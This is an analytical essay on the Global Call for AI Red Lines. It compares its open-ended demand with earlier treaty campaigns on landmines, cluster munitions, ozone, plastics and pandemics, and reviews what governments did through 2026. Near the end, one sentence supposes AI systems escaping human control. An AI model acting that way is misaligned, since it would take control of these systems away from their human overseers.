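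Fearon's best evidence comes from the Cold War. In a memo from June 1955, Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He saw the arms race as costly but expected the Soviet bloc to reach its limit first, and he did not want the United States to give up its bargaining power without getting enough in return. An American or Chinese official who expects their country to be further ahead in AI in three years has a similar reason to wait.

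Spy satellites made it possible to check limits on missiles, but the United States and the Soviet Union still argued over which missiles to count. The tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for could lead to similar arguments. If governments could verify a slowdown, they would have more reason to fight over its terms, because they would expect to be held to them.

But Fearon may underrate cheating in some areas. Daniel Drezner (2000) found that economic sanctions imposed by several countries together fail because of problems with enforcement, not bargaining. Companies evade the sanctions for profit, and governments backslide. A limit on AI would tempt companies to evade it in much the same way.

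The model also allows only two deals, while real negotiators can usually offer something in between. In the standard models with compromise offers, states that know each other's preferences agree immediately. If they are unsure of each other's preferences, a state may delay agreement to show that it isn't desperate.

Another way to reduce delay is to make the agreement temporary. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperating will last only a short time, because they have less to gain from a better deal. A two-year limit on training runs would probably be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, though governments would still worry about setting a precedent. The Global Call's organisers have made a temporary agreement harder for themselves by defining red lines as limits that hold under any circumstances.

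### What a call for talks can change

In the two-state game, both governments already know what they stand to gain, but real governments may not have thought about it. Fearon notes that new scientific knowledge can lead governments to see benefits in environmental cooperation that they had overlooked, and a well-publicised letter about AI could have a similar effect. The day after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. He did not need the letter to have that discussion, but the letter gave reporters a reason to ask him about the subject.

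Campaigners can also make having no agreement worse for states. If each state in the game lost 1 a year from the lack of one, perhaps through public anger, a state holding out would lose 2 a year instead of 1. At a discount rate of 10%, the average wait would fall from ten years to five. Fearon describes a similar pressure in world trade talks, where the longer they went on, the more politically damaging it became for any country to look responsible for their failure.

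Putting off the choices helps only if the public blames governments for refusing to settle them. A government that only wants to avoid looking obstructive can attend every meeting and still refuse to agree.

The pressure may also fall unevenly, because campaigners can embarrass an elected government more easily than one that controls its press. In a version of Fearon's model where each state hides how much it suffers without a deal, the state that suffers less holds out longer and tends to get its way. If campaigners put pressure only on Washington, they might get an agreement sooner, but on Beijing's terms. Some signatories would gladly accept that, though presumably not Dylan Moore of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* but wanted the United States to keep its lead.

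A procedural demand can also affect who takes part. States in a negotiation can threaten to make a deal without one that holds out. France and Germany did this to Britain in the 1980s during the talks on the Single European Act, which created the EU's single market. The threat is much weaker against a state the others need. Forty governments could go ahead without Britain on frontier AI, but a limit on large training runs would achieve little without the United States.

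The choice of negotiators also influences which limits are proposed. Health officials are likely to think of engineered viruses, and a defence ministry may try to keep weapons off the agenda. Fearon points out that rules about who can make which offers, and in what order, can affect both the content of a deal and the chance of reaching one. Campaigners who don't want to name a limit could therefore still push for a particular forum or chair. The Global Call's letter addresses "governments" and doesn't call for a particular forum or chair.

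### How Australia's republicans split

Australia's failed referendum on becoming a republic shows what can happen when people who agree in principle have to vote on a specific proposal. In February 1998, after two weeks of debate, the convention that chose the proposal voted 73 to 57 for a president appointed by Parliament, with 22 abstentions, according to Higley and McAllister. Much like the states in Fearon's model, some supporters of a directly elected president were holding out. They abstained because they expected the proposal to fail and a second referendum to offer direct election.

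The election analyst Kevin Bonham collected polls from the campaign in *Losing The Republic Like It's 1999* (2023). In August 1999, a Nielsen poll found that Australians favoured a republic in general by 54% to 32%. When the pollsters described a republic whose president would be chosen by two-thirds of Parliament, support fell to 31%, with 55% against.

This collapse exaggerates the effect of naming a model, because the second question did not mention that the president would replace the Queen. A third version mentioned the Queen but not the method of choosing the president, and 57% supported it. The government then agreed to put both facts on the ballot paper. Most polls using the final question showed Yes level or slightly ahead until late October.

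Among voters who had decided, 63% supported a republic in general, 36% supported the version that mentioned only Parliament's role, and 45% voted Yes in the referendum. The 18-point drop from the general idea to the final vote is still large, but the details of the proposal did not cause all of it, since the No campaign had three months to change people's minds and the prime minister, John Howard, opposed a republic.

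Some republicans accused Howard of rigging the vote by making people choose a particular model. An article in the magazine Inside Story points out that the constitution required a particular model. Australians could not amend it with a general statement that they wanted a republic, so the republicans would have had to face their disagreement eventually.

Their opponents took advantage of it. The official No committee included two republicans who wanted a directly elected president, and its campaign attacked the proposal as a "politicians' republic". Five days before the vote, the opposition leader, Kim Beazley, tried to win back supporters of direct election by promising a second referendum, on that question, if Yes won and his party took office. Bonham thinks this may have moved the polls a little, but too late.

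Those who voted No in the hope of a better offer have not received one, and Australia remains a monarchy. Higley and McAllister noted in 2002 that Australians had only once approved a proposal they had previously rejected.

The Global Call's supporters could split in the same way over a treaty that covered only autonomous weapons. But negotiators can put several limits into one agreement, whereas an Australian who wanted an elected president could only vote Yes or No.

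### Whether talks change what people want

The best argument for putting off the choices is that people may not yet know what they want. The examples so far have assumed that they do. People who discuss the options might learn something that changes their minds, and a choice that looked hopeless at the start could become easy.

Australia also provides evidence for this. Two weeks before the referendum, researchers brought 347 voters, recruited from a random sample, to Canberra for a weekend. The voters had received briefing papers with arguments for and against each option, and in Canberra they talked in small groups and questioned experts and politicians. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Deliberation and Referendum Voting* that support for the proposal rose from 57% to 73%. People's first choices changed even more.

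| First choice | Before the weekend | After the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| President appointed by Parliament | 21% | 64% |
| President elected by the people | 51.5% | 20.5% |
| No republic | 27.5% | 15.7% |

Many of the voters apparently concluded that an election would make the presidency political. The share who wanted a president from outside politics rose from 53% to 88%. Their average score on five factual questions about the existing system and the proposal also rose, from 39% to 70%.

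Bonham called the result "obviously silly" and complained that the group had leaned towards Yes from the beginning. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge a small difference: 57% of attendees had planned to vote Yes, compared with 51% of people who were interviewed but did not attend. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it is far too small to explain the shift in first choices. Opinions within most of the groups also became more alike, so some people may have just gone along with the others. Luskin and colleagues think opinions converged partly because people in all the groups were moving towards Yes.

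A more serious problem for the argument is that diplomats differ from these voters. Most of the voters had known little about the subject and had no one to answer to. The delegates at the 1998 convention had much firmer views and ended two weeks of talks divided. Government negotiators arrive with instructions, so they are probably more like the delegates.

States also have an incentive to misrepresent their private information about their strength and resolve, as Fearon (1995) argued in earlier work on the causes of war. A government that badly needs an AI agreement will not want to admit this, because the other side would then demand more. Talking is unlikely to reveal such information. In Fearon's bargaining model, states reveal it by holding out, which causes the delay that campaigners want to avoid.

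Talks are more useful for finding out facts that neither side has a reason to hide. Suppose joint tests convinced State 2 that autonomous weapons were more dangerous to its own troops than it had thought, so that limit A was worth 3 to it instead of 1. Both states could then accept limit A without losing anything. But the tests could also widen the disagreement by showing State 2 that limit A would leave its borders undefended, which would make the limit worth less to it than no agreement.

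The weekend in Canberra supports early talks more than it supports leaving the options open. The voters compared named options and learned what each would involve, rather than discussing whether Australia should have some kind of republic. Governments could do the same with a short list of draft red lines, even if nobody had yet agreed to any of them.

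## Earlier treaty campaigns that began with open terms

Governments have in the past started treaty talks without agreeing on what the treaty would prohibit. In February 2007, 46 of them promised to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", although they disagreed about which ones did. (A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens to scatter many small explosives.) The governments agreed on a definition fifteen months later. Other talks that began with open terms have gone on for years without settling them.

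| Case | Fixed at the start | Left open | Who drafted | Consensus needed? | Date set | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1996–97 | A total ban on anti-personnel mines | The exact definition, deadlines and checks | Austria | No, two-thirds could decide | End of 1997 | Treaty signed in December 1997 |
| Cluster munitions, 2007–08 | A ban on those that cause "unacceptable harm" | Which ones cause it | A core group of seven governments | No, a vote was possible | End of 2008 | Treaty with a definition, May 2008 |
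| Ozone layer, 1985–87 | A duty to take "appropriate measures" | Which chemicals to cut, and how far | Government experts and the UN Environment Programme | In practice, among the biggest producers | 1987, if possible | Protocol with cuts, September 1987 |
| Plastics, since 2022 | A binding treaty on the full life cycle of plastic | Whether to limit production | The committee's chairs | In practice, yes | End of 2024 | No treaty |
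| Pandemics, since 2021 | Some international instrument on pandemics | How to share pathogens and vaccines | The leaders of the talks | In practice, yes | May 2024 | Agreement adopted in May 2025, with a key annex unfinished |
| Nuclear disarmament, since 1968 | A duty to negotiate | The steps, dates and checks | Nobody in particular | Yes, among the nuclear powers | None | No disarmament treaty that binds all the nuclear powers |

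### Landmines: the ban came first

The landmine campaigners named the limit before negotiations began. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 and sign a ban on anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person. The invitation surprised the governments attending. Maslen and Herby, who attended the later talks for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that only about 50 governments then supported a total ban. Axworthy set a deadline about 15 months away, as the Global Call's signatories did, but unlike them he told governments what they would be signing.

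Within weeks, Austria circulated a draft that prohibited governments from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using anti-personnel mines, but it left a lot to settle. An existing agreement defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, and the ICRC feared that armies would claim some other primary purpose for theirs. Austria removed the word "primarily". The deadline for destroying stockpiles grew from one year to four, and the deadline for clearing mined land from five years to ten, with extensions for the worst-affected countries. These disputes were serious, but negotiators can compromise on a deadline much more easily than on whether to ban a weapon.

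They also left enforcement until late and kept it light. Some governments wanted detailed inspections, while others thought a clear rule mattered more. The ICRC urged governments not to let verification stand in the way of the ban. The final treaty relies mainly on regular reports from each member and on fact-finding missions when someone suspects a breach. The Global Call's signatories, by contrast, have demanded enforcement first.

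The organisers of the landmine talks also made it hard for opponents to block them. Only governments that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban could vote at the final conference, in Oslo, and if they could not reach consensus on an issue, a two-thirds majority could decide it. The United States joined late and asked for exceptions, including one for the mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and it pulled out. The Acronym Institute reported that the fuss over the US departure led to no substantive changes in the draft. More than 120 governments signed the treaty that December.

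The United States, Russia and China have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia announced that they were leaving it, so even a clear ban may not last when governments feel threatened.

### The promise to ban "unacceptable harm"

The campaign against cluster munitions copied much of this, but its members could not agree on a total ban. Many of the small bombs in these weapons, called submunitions, fail to explode on landing and kill civilians years later, much as mines do. Israel had used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon in 2006.

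UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, a history by the disarmament researcher John Borrie, describes a meeting of the Cluster Munition Coalition's leaders in January 2007. Some members wanted the coalition to demand an unequivocal ban. Others, including Human Rights Watch, preferred a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, which they thought would attract more governments. They compromised on a ban on those "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", though hardly anyone at the meeting seems to have liked the wording. They also agreed that members could still campaign for a total ban.

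Open terms suited the Norwegian government, which was organising a conference on cluster munitions in Oslo the next month. A Norwegian diplomat and his Mexican colleague trimmed the conference's declaration until, they hoped, "it would be impossible for many countries not to support it". Norway's foreign minister opened the conference without mentioning a ban or prohibition. The hosts had hoped for about 30 governments, and 49 came. According to Swissinfo's *Ban on cluster munitions moves one step closer*, only Poland, Romania and Japan did not approve the declaration. Britain, France and Germany approved it, although all three used or made cluster munitions.

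Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and the Global Call's other organisers left their limits open for much the same reason. But the states that endorsed the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007) had settled far more. They named one type of weapon, promised a legally binding ban by 2008 on using, making, transferring and stockpiling the harmful kinds, and scheduled four more meetings. The bomblets that had littered Lebanon were an obvious candidate for the ban, though nobody could yet say where it would stop. The declaration was therefore a substantive promise with a vague threshold, closer to the red lines that scientists named in Beijing in 2024 than to the Global Call. The governments were also committing themselves, while the Global Call's signatories can only ask governments to do so.

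### How negotiators defined a cluster munition

By December 2007, when 138 countries met in Vienna, the governments leading the talks had removed the phrase "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" from their draft. The draft now defined cluster munitions broadly, banned them all, and left a few spaces for exceptions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for an exception, whereas earlier talks had put the burden on whoever wanted to ban one. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, concludes that the earlier vague promise and this "define-and-ban" structure together allowed states to converge.

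The states negotiating the cluster munition ban were slow to agree. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) describes two camps. The "like-minded" states, mostly military allies of the United States, wanted exceptions for weapons they owned or might buy. The "teetotallers", mainly developing countries, wanted no exceptions for explosive submunitions.

New evidence weakened one of the main arguments for exceptions. Several like-minded states owned the M85, a submunition, and argued that it was acceptable because some versions were designed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on landing. Norwegian researchers and a British bomb-disposal expert compared test results with the unexploded M85s Israel had left in Lebanon, and showed that the self-destruct feature was not reliable enough.

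The chairs also kept control of the text. At a meeting in Wellington in February 2008, New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, refused to let the like-minded states rewrite the draft line by line. The draft went to the final conference as the "basic proposal", and their amendments went as other proposals. The distinction could have mattered if the conference had voted, as the like-minded states feared it would.

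In Dublin that May, MacKay went through the proposed exceptions one at a time and asked what each would mean for civilians. Borrie thought that most of the criteria "failed to stand up to scrutiny" and were excuses for keeping weapons already in stock. The text that survived is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010). A cluster munition is a conventional weapon designed to scatter explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The definition leaves out weapons that release only smoke, flares or electronic effects, and those built purely for air defence. It also leaves out any weapon that meets all five of these conditions:

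- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

A German and a French-Swedish artillery shell stayed legal under these conditions. The M85 did not, because its self-destruct mechanism meets only one of the five. An inspector can apply most of the test by counting, weighing and reading a manual, without judging how much harm is acceptable. But weight and number are only proxies for harm, so a light submunition that never hurt a civilian would still be illegal. The proposal to halt AI development once models can complete two-month tasks has the same drawback.

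Politics settled the dispute after technical argument had failed to. Several retired British generals publicly called for a ban, and in the last week of talks Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to give up all of Britain's cluster munitions. In return for accepting a strict definition, America's allies got a clause letting their troops keep fighting alongside countries that use the weapons. The coalition's campaigners sharply criticised the clause. On 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed out of the talks.

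### The same weapon, with a veto

While these talks went on, many of the same diplomats were discussing cluster munitions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members include the big military powers and decide by consensus. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention.

In June 2007 the United States announced that it supported negotiations there but had "taken no position as to the outcome of the negotiations". Some diplomats suspected that it wanted to stop its allies from drifting towards the Oslo talks. This suggests that a government can agree to negotiate as a way of avoiding substantive demands.

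Russia used the lack of an agreed definition as a reason to go slowly. A one-page working definition from January 2008 contained 40 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed words, and could be read in more than 50 ways. The talks ended in late 2011 without an agreement. By then more than 50 states, most of them members of the new treaty, were refusing a weaker text that they thought would undermine that treaty.

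This is the best comparison available, because the weapon and the years were the same. It suggests that leaving the definition open did much less damage when no single government could block agreement on it. But the two groups of governments differed, and those least willing to give up the weapon had stayed out of the Oslo talks. Borrie acknowledges the complaint that the treaty was possible only because those governments were absent, but answers that this shows how much a minority of users and producers dominates elsewhere.

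### The ozone layer

The ozone treaties are the strongest precedent for the Global Call, because governments started without limits and later agreed to ones that bound the leading producers. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, but not to cut any chemical.

Negotiators had tried to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most important ozone-depleting chemicals, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most sprays, while the European Community wanted to cap the capacity to produce them. Each side proposed roughly what it already did at home, so neither would have had to change much under its own proposal. When they could not agree, they passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme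 to continue working toward a protocol, in 1987 if possible.

Two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC maker, announced its support for international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then required staged cuts to half those levels by the late 1990s. It also froze the use of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply.

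The protocol also required members to stop buying the chemicals from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members could tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote that bound all of them. In 1990, richer countries agreed to phase out the CFCs completely by 2000.

An AI agreement could develop in the same way, with a vague convention followed by strict limits. But the Vienna negotiators already knew which chemicals were at issue and were debating how to reduce them. The Global Call does not identify its target as specifically. The American government was also pressing for cuts while American companies made a large share of the world's CFCs. A protocol that Washington opposed would have been much weaker.

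### Plastics and pathogens

The UN's plastics talks began with an open mandate and have gone badly. In March 2022, governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty to end plastic pollution, covering the "full life cycle" of plastics, but did not say whether it should limit plastic production. They gave themselves two years (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026), but after more than four there is still no treaty. Rounds in Busan and Geneva ended without agreement (Jendrischik, *Plastikabkommen*, 2026), and the next is scheduled for March 2027 in Nairobi.

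About 100 countries want the plastics treaty to address the growth in plastic production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, published on 5 December 2026. The European Union says it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on production.

The mandate's wording let all sides start negotiating in 2022, and each side now quotes it as a reason not to give way. Senegal's delegate says the mandate is clear enough to define the treaty's scope. An environmental group says that leaving out production limits ignores it. The head of an American industry group says the mandate is "to end plastic pollution, not rewrite the rules on chemicals".

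The committee's chair, Julio Cordano, has tried to settle the matter with a new article on scope. It contains optional wording that would exclude from the treaty either the production of new plastic or just the level of production. It also says the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Plastics consist mostly of chemicals from oil and gas, so Cordano has had to explain that plastic products are not derivatives "in this concept". Critics say the paper reads like an American and Saudi wish list. He still thinks the differences can be resolved, and a deal in March is possible, but the countries are divided over much the same choice they left open in 2022.

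The 100 countries could try to sign a treaty of their own, as the opponents of landmines did. A separate plastics treaty would do less good than the landmine treaty, because an army that gives up its mines protects people even if its neighbours keep theirs, while a company could move plastic production to a country outside the treaty. AI companies might also move large training runs to countries outside an agreement.

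The World Health Organization (WHO) moved a similar dispute out of the main text of its pandemic agreement. Its members began work on the agreement in December 2021 and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. Countries where dangerous new diseases appear did not want to hand over samples and then wait for vaccines that rich countries had bought first. Countries with large drug companies wanted the samples quickly and with few conditions. On 20 May 2025 the members adopted the agreement, which the WHO calls legally binding, and left most of the details of exchanging samples for vaccines to an annex.

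However, no country can sign the agreement without the annex. The members had hoped to finish it by May 2026. They now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that in September 2026 members were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Some delegations saw no reason to rush, but one of the agreement's architects disagreed in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

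After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The annex may well succeed, and the agreement itself already fixed some important terms, including a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic. But anyone who had demanded "a pandemic agreement by 2025" could have claimed success 18 months ago, and the agreement is still not in force.

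### A duty to negotiate

A treaty can itself contain something close to a procedural demand. Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them. In exchange, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate, but the article set no timetable or list of steps.

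The UN General Assembly later asked the International Court of Justice whether nuclear weapons were ever legal. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the court read Article VI strictly, as more than a "mere obligation of conduct". A doctor has an obligation of conduct to treat a patient properly, without guaranteeing a cure. In the court's view, the nuclear powers must achieve disarmament by negotiating in good faith. The judges agreed unanimously that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion.

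This reading has made little practical difference. An advisory opinion does not bind states, and the court set no date by which failure to disarm would count as a breach. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued several nuclear powers for failing to negotiate. Three cases went ahead, against Britain, India and Pakistan. The court dismissed them because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, so it never considered whether the three countries had negotiated in good faith.

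The world still has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The largest cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow around the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed. The treaty's firm rules, which forbid most members to acquire nuclear weapons, have worked much better than its duty to negotiate disarmament.

Another duty to negotiate did lead to a ban. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also promised to continue negotiating in good faith towards a ban on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. So a promise to negotiate can work when it specifies the intended result, though this one took about 20 years.

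### The precedents that the organisers cite

In its FAQ, the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists eight agreements to show that international red lines are possible. They include the nuclear, biological, chemical and landmine treaties and the Montreal Protocol. The FAQ says that when inaction would be catastrophic, humanity has "consistently come together to establish binding rules".

The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward example. It has no inspectors, and a government that suspects cheating can only complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Members spent several years negotiating a system of checks, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A reader raised the problem with the organisers soon after the launch. They replied that they knew about it and that their letter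 mentions verification and enforcement for this reason. That is a fair answer, but the FAQ still cites the convention, without any caveat, as proof that cooperation works.

The history also suggests that light enforcement can be enough when violations are easy to see. A landmine leaves a crater and a victim, so journalists and aid workers can expose a government that uses one, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant from outside. A limit on AI-run surveillance cameras may be closer to a landmine ban, while a limit on what a company trains in its own data centre is closer to a ban on biological weapons.

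The 2005 Declaration on Human Cloning was a worse outcome, because it is not binding. Almost every government opposed cloning to produce a baby, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against it. Some governments, including the United States, refused to ban this without also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which others wanted to allow. The General Assembly passed the declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Governments could not pass a ban that nearly all of them wanted, so agreement that AI needs some red lines may do little to produce a treaty.

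The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons supports the organisers' narrower claim that smaller countries can make binding law without the great powers, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, is more encouraging. Governments started with a list of topics and worked out the rules later, though it took them nearly two decades.

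### What the successes have in common

The cluster munition and ozone negotiators settled their open terms within three years. In both cases, governments already knew which weapon or group of chemicals they meant to restrict. A few people controlled the draft and pushed for a single text. Striking new evidence emerged during the talks. Those who had to give something up could manage without it, since armies had other weapons and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes.

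The plastics and pandemic negotiators missed their deadlines, so a deadline was not enough to secure a treaty, though it may have helped. Naming the subject was not enough either, because the plastics negotiators did that in 2022. The ability to outvote or exclude opponents explains fairly well why the two weapons treaties succeeded while other talks stalled. It explains the ozone protocol less well, since either the United States or the European Community could have made the cuts nearly worthless by refusing to join. Frontier AI resembles ozone because an agreement among smaller countries would achieve little without the United States and China.

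The Global Call has a deadline, which seems to be the least important of these conditions, but it has no agreed subject and no government drafting a text. The evidence about AI is changing quickly, which may help. Substitutes are harder to find, though. A company that stops making CFCs can sell another coolant, but it is not obvious what a company would sell in place of the world's most capable AI model.

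These cases do not prove a general rule, because successful campaigns are usually better known than failed ones. The eight agreements in the organisers' FAQ would look much less typical in a list of every call for a treaty since 1945. The cluster munition campaigners also deliberately adapted what had worked for landmines, so those two treaties are not fully independent evidence.

With so few cases, some pattern will probably appear by luck. The table contains three successes and three unfinished cases. If a condition has no effect on the result and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, the chance that it is present in all three successes and absent from all three unfinished cases is 1/2⁶, or one in 64. Someone who checks 20 unrelated conditions of this kind has about a 27% chance, or 1 − (63/64)²⁰, of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

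It is also hard to tell whether open terms cause trouble or just accompany it. Governments leave a choice open when they disagree about it, and they might have disagreed just as long if they had had to choose at the start. The plastics talks would probably have been difficult under any mandate. If the mandate had included a limit on production, the United States and Saudi Arabia might have refused to start negotiating.

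## What governments did before the end-of-2026 deadline

On 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had still not agreed on any red lines for AI. But in the ten weeks from 21 September, political leaders and AI companies signed or proposed five texts about controlling frontier AI. Whether the Global Call's deadline influenced this depends partly on how deadlines affect negotiators.

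### What a deadline does to a negotiation

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker tested this in the laboratory for *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). Two strangers at separate computers had a few minutes to divide lottery tickets, each of which gave its owner a small chance of winning a cash prize. If they had not agreed when time ran out, neither got anything.

A large share of the agreements came just before the deadline. Changing the experimental conditions affected how people divided the tickets but had little effect on how many agreed at the last minute. In 1983, Gerald Williams found a similar delay in lawsuits. In one sample, 70% of the cases settled in the last 30 days before the trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

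One reason is that a deadline favors whoever makes the last offer. If neither side loses anything by waiting, the one who makes that offer can keep nearly everything, because the other must accept a little or get nothing. Both sides therefore want to go last, and they sometimes wait too long to reach a deal. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, a later experiment, pairs with less time made similar opening proposals and concessions but reached agreement less often. The effect was stronger when their opening proposals conflicted more, which suggests that deadlines may work poorly for governments that start far apart on AI.

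If governments have no agreement by 1 January 2027, they can meet again in the spring and make the same offers. In laboratory bargaining experiments, by contrast, the prize disappears when time runs out, and in a lawsuit a court takes over the decision.

The two-state game shows how much this matters. Each state gains 3 from its favourite limit, 1 from the other's and nothing without an agreement. Suppose each state either insists on its favourite limit or gives in on the last day. If only one insists, they adopt its limit. If both give in, they toss a coin to choose the limit, and each gains 2 on average. If both insist, the day ends without a deal.

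Say that each state insists with probability *q*. Under a binding deadline, insisting is worth 3(1 − *q*), because it pays only if the other state gives in, and giving in is worth 2 − *q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1/2, so the states fail to agree a quarter of the time. But if the date comes from petitioners, the states can play the same game again later. Let *s* be the share of the game's value that survives the delay. Each state is now equally happy to insist or give in when

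*sq*² + 2(1 − *s*)*q* = 1.

| Share of the value that survives the date (*s*) | Chance that each state insists | Chance of a deal on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (a binding deadline) | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 73% | 46% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

The table shows why a deadline puts little pressure on governments when missing it does them little harm, though real negotiators can compromise and the game also has solutions in which one state always gives in. A government can wait unless it expects AI systems to escape human control soon, in which case an agreement in 2028 might come too late to be of much use.

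A deadline set by petitioners can still be useful. Journalists can ask on that day what has happened, and campaigners can plan around it, as the organisers had done in some detail.

### The organisers' route through 2026

The first major event was the AI summit in India in February, where organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines. The campaign's list of what has happened since its launch mentions the summit only as the setting for one of its own workshops. The organisers would surely have mentioned a red line if governments had endorsed one there.

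They also hoped that the UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that the panel published a warning in June that AI could do catastrophic damage, with or without a malicious person directing it, and that governments were failing to keep up. The warning helps people who want limits but doesn't specify where to set them. Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio co-chair the panel, but their own views do not automatically become its findings.

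The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers had hoped delegates would define red lines there. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by calling for every data centre to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also announced that more than 20 countries supported a network to help poorer countries develop AI skills.

Guterres's most specific proposal was a Child Safety Pledge. Under it, no company would let its AI generate sexual images of children, and none would offer children an AI system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to a person. These limits are clear enough that anyone could name an act that would break them. But Guterres asked countries to adopt them as a pledge and did not propose a treaty.

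The next Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, about five months after the Global Call's deadline.

The last step in the organisers' plan was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers opening talks on a treaty. The closest governments came was a declaration by a group of leaders in September, which did not open negotiations.

### Six workshops and no threshold

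The campaign's own meetings went better. In six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. They brought in representatives from Brazil, Britain, Canada, Denmark, India, Japan, Singapore, the European Union and UNESCO, and researchers from AI companies. They also spoke to diplomats from more than twenty countries.

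The organisers write that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop, which they take as a sign of "potential convergence on what counts as unacceptable". "Independently" is somewhat overstated, because the same campaign convened the meetings and all six areas appear among the examples of red lines in its FAQ. Many participants had probably seen similar lists before they arrived. The agreement would be stronger evidence of convergence if organisations as different as a defence ministry and a children's charity had drawn up the same list without talking to the campaign.

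The organisers report no threshold that participants agreed on at any workshop. Even the specific red lines from the London meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries lacked full consensus. The six areas are subjects for an agreement, and disputes over definitions, like those between Oliver Habryka and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, begin once people have chosen a subject.

Work by an existing treaty body may be more useful. In March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons started a list of ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons. A treaty already bans these weapons, and inspectors enforce it, so the organisation's members only have to work out what AI changes.

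Some of the campaign's other evidence of progress is weak. In the same account of events since September 2025, the organisers write that political leaders including Pope Francis have voiced support for binding international guardrails, but Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch.

### The older deadline for autonomous weapons

In July 2023 Guterres also set a 2026 deadline, asking governments to conclude a binding treaty by then banning weapons that select and attack people without human control. Unlike the Global Call's signatories, he specified the limit he wanted. He had wide support, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on these weapons.

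The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision, as happened with cluster munitions. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to a conference in 2026. This turned Guterres's substantive demand into a procedural one, because governments would still have had to negotiate the treaty even if the experts had agreed on every element.

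The year is ending without a treaty. In Geneva in July, Guterres was still appealing for controls, and Johnson described "killer robots" as already the norm on the battlefield.

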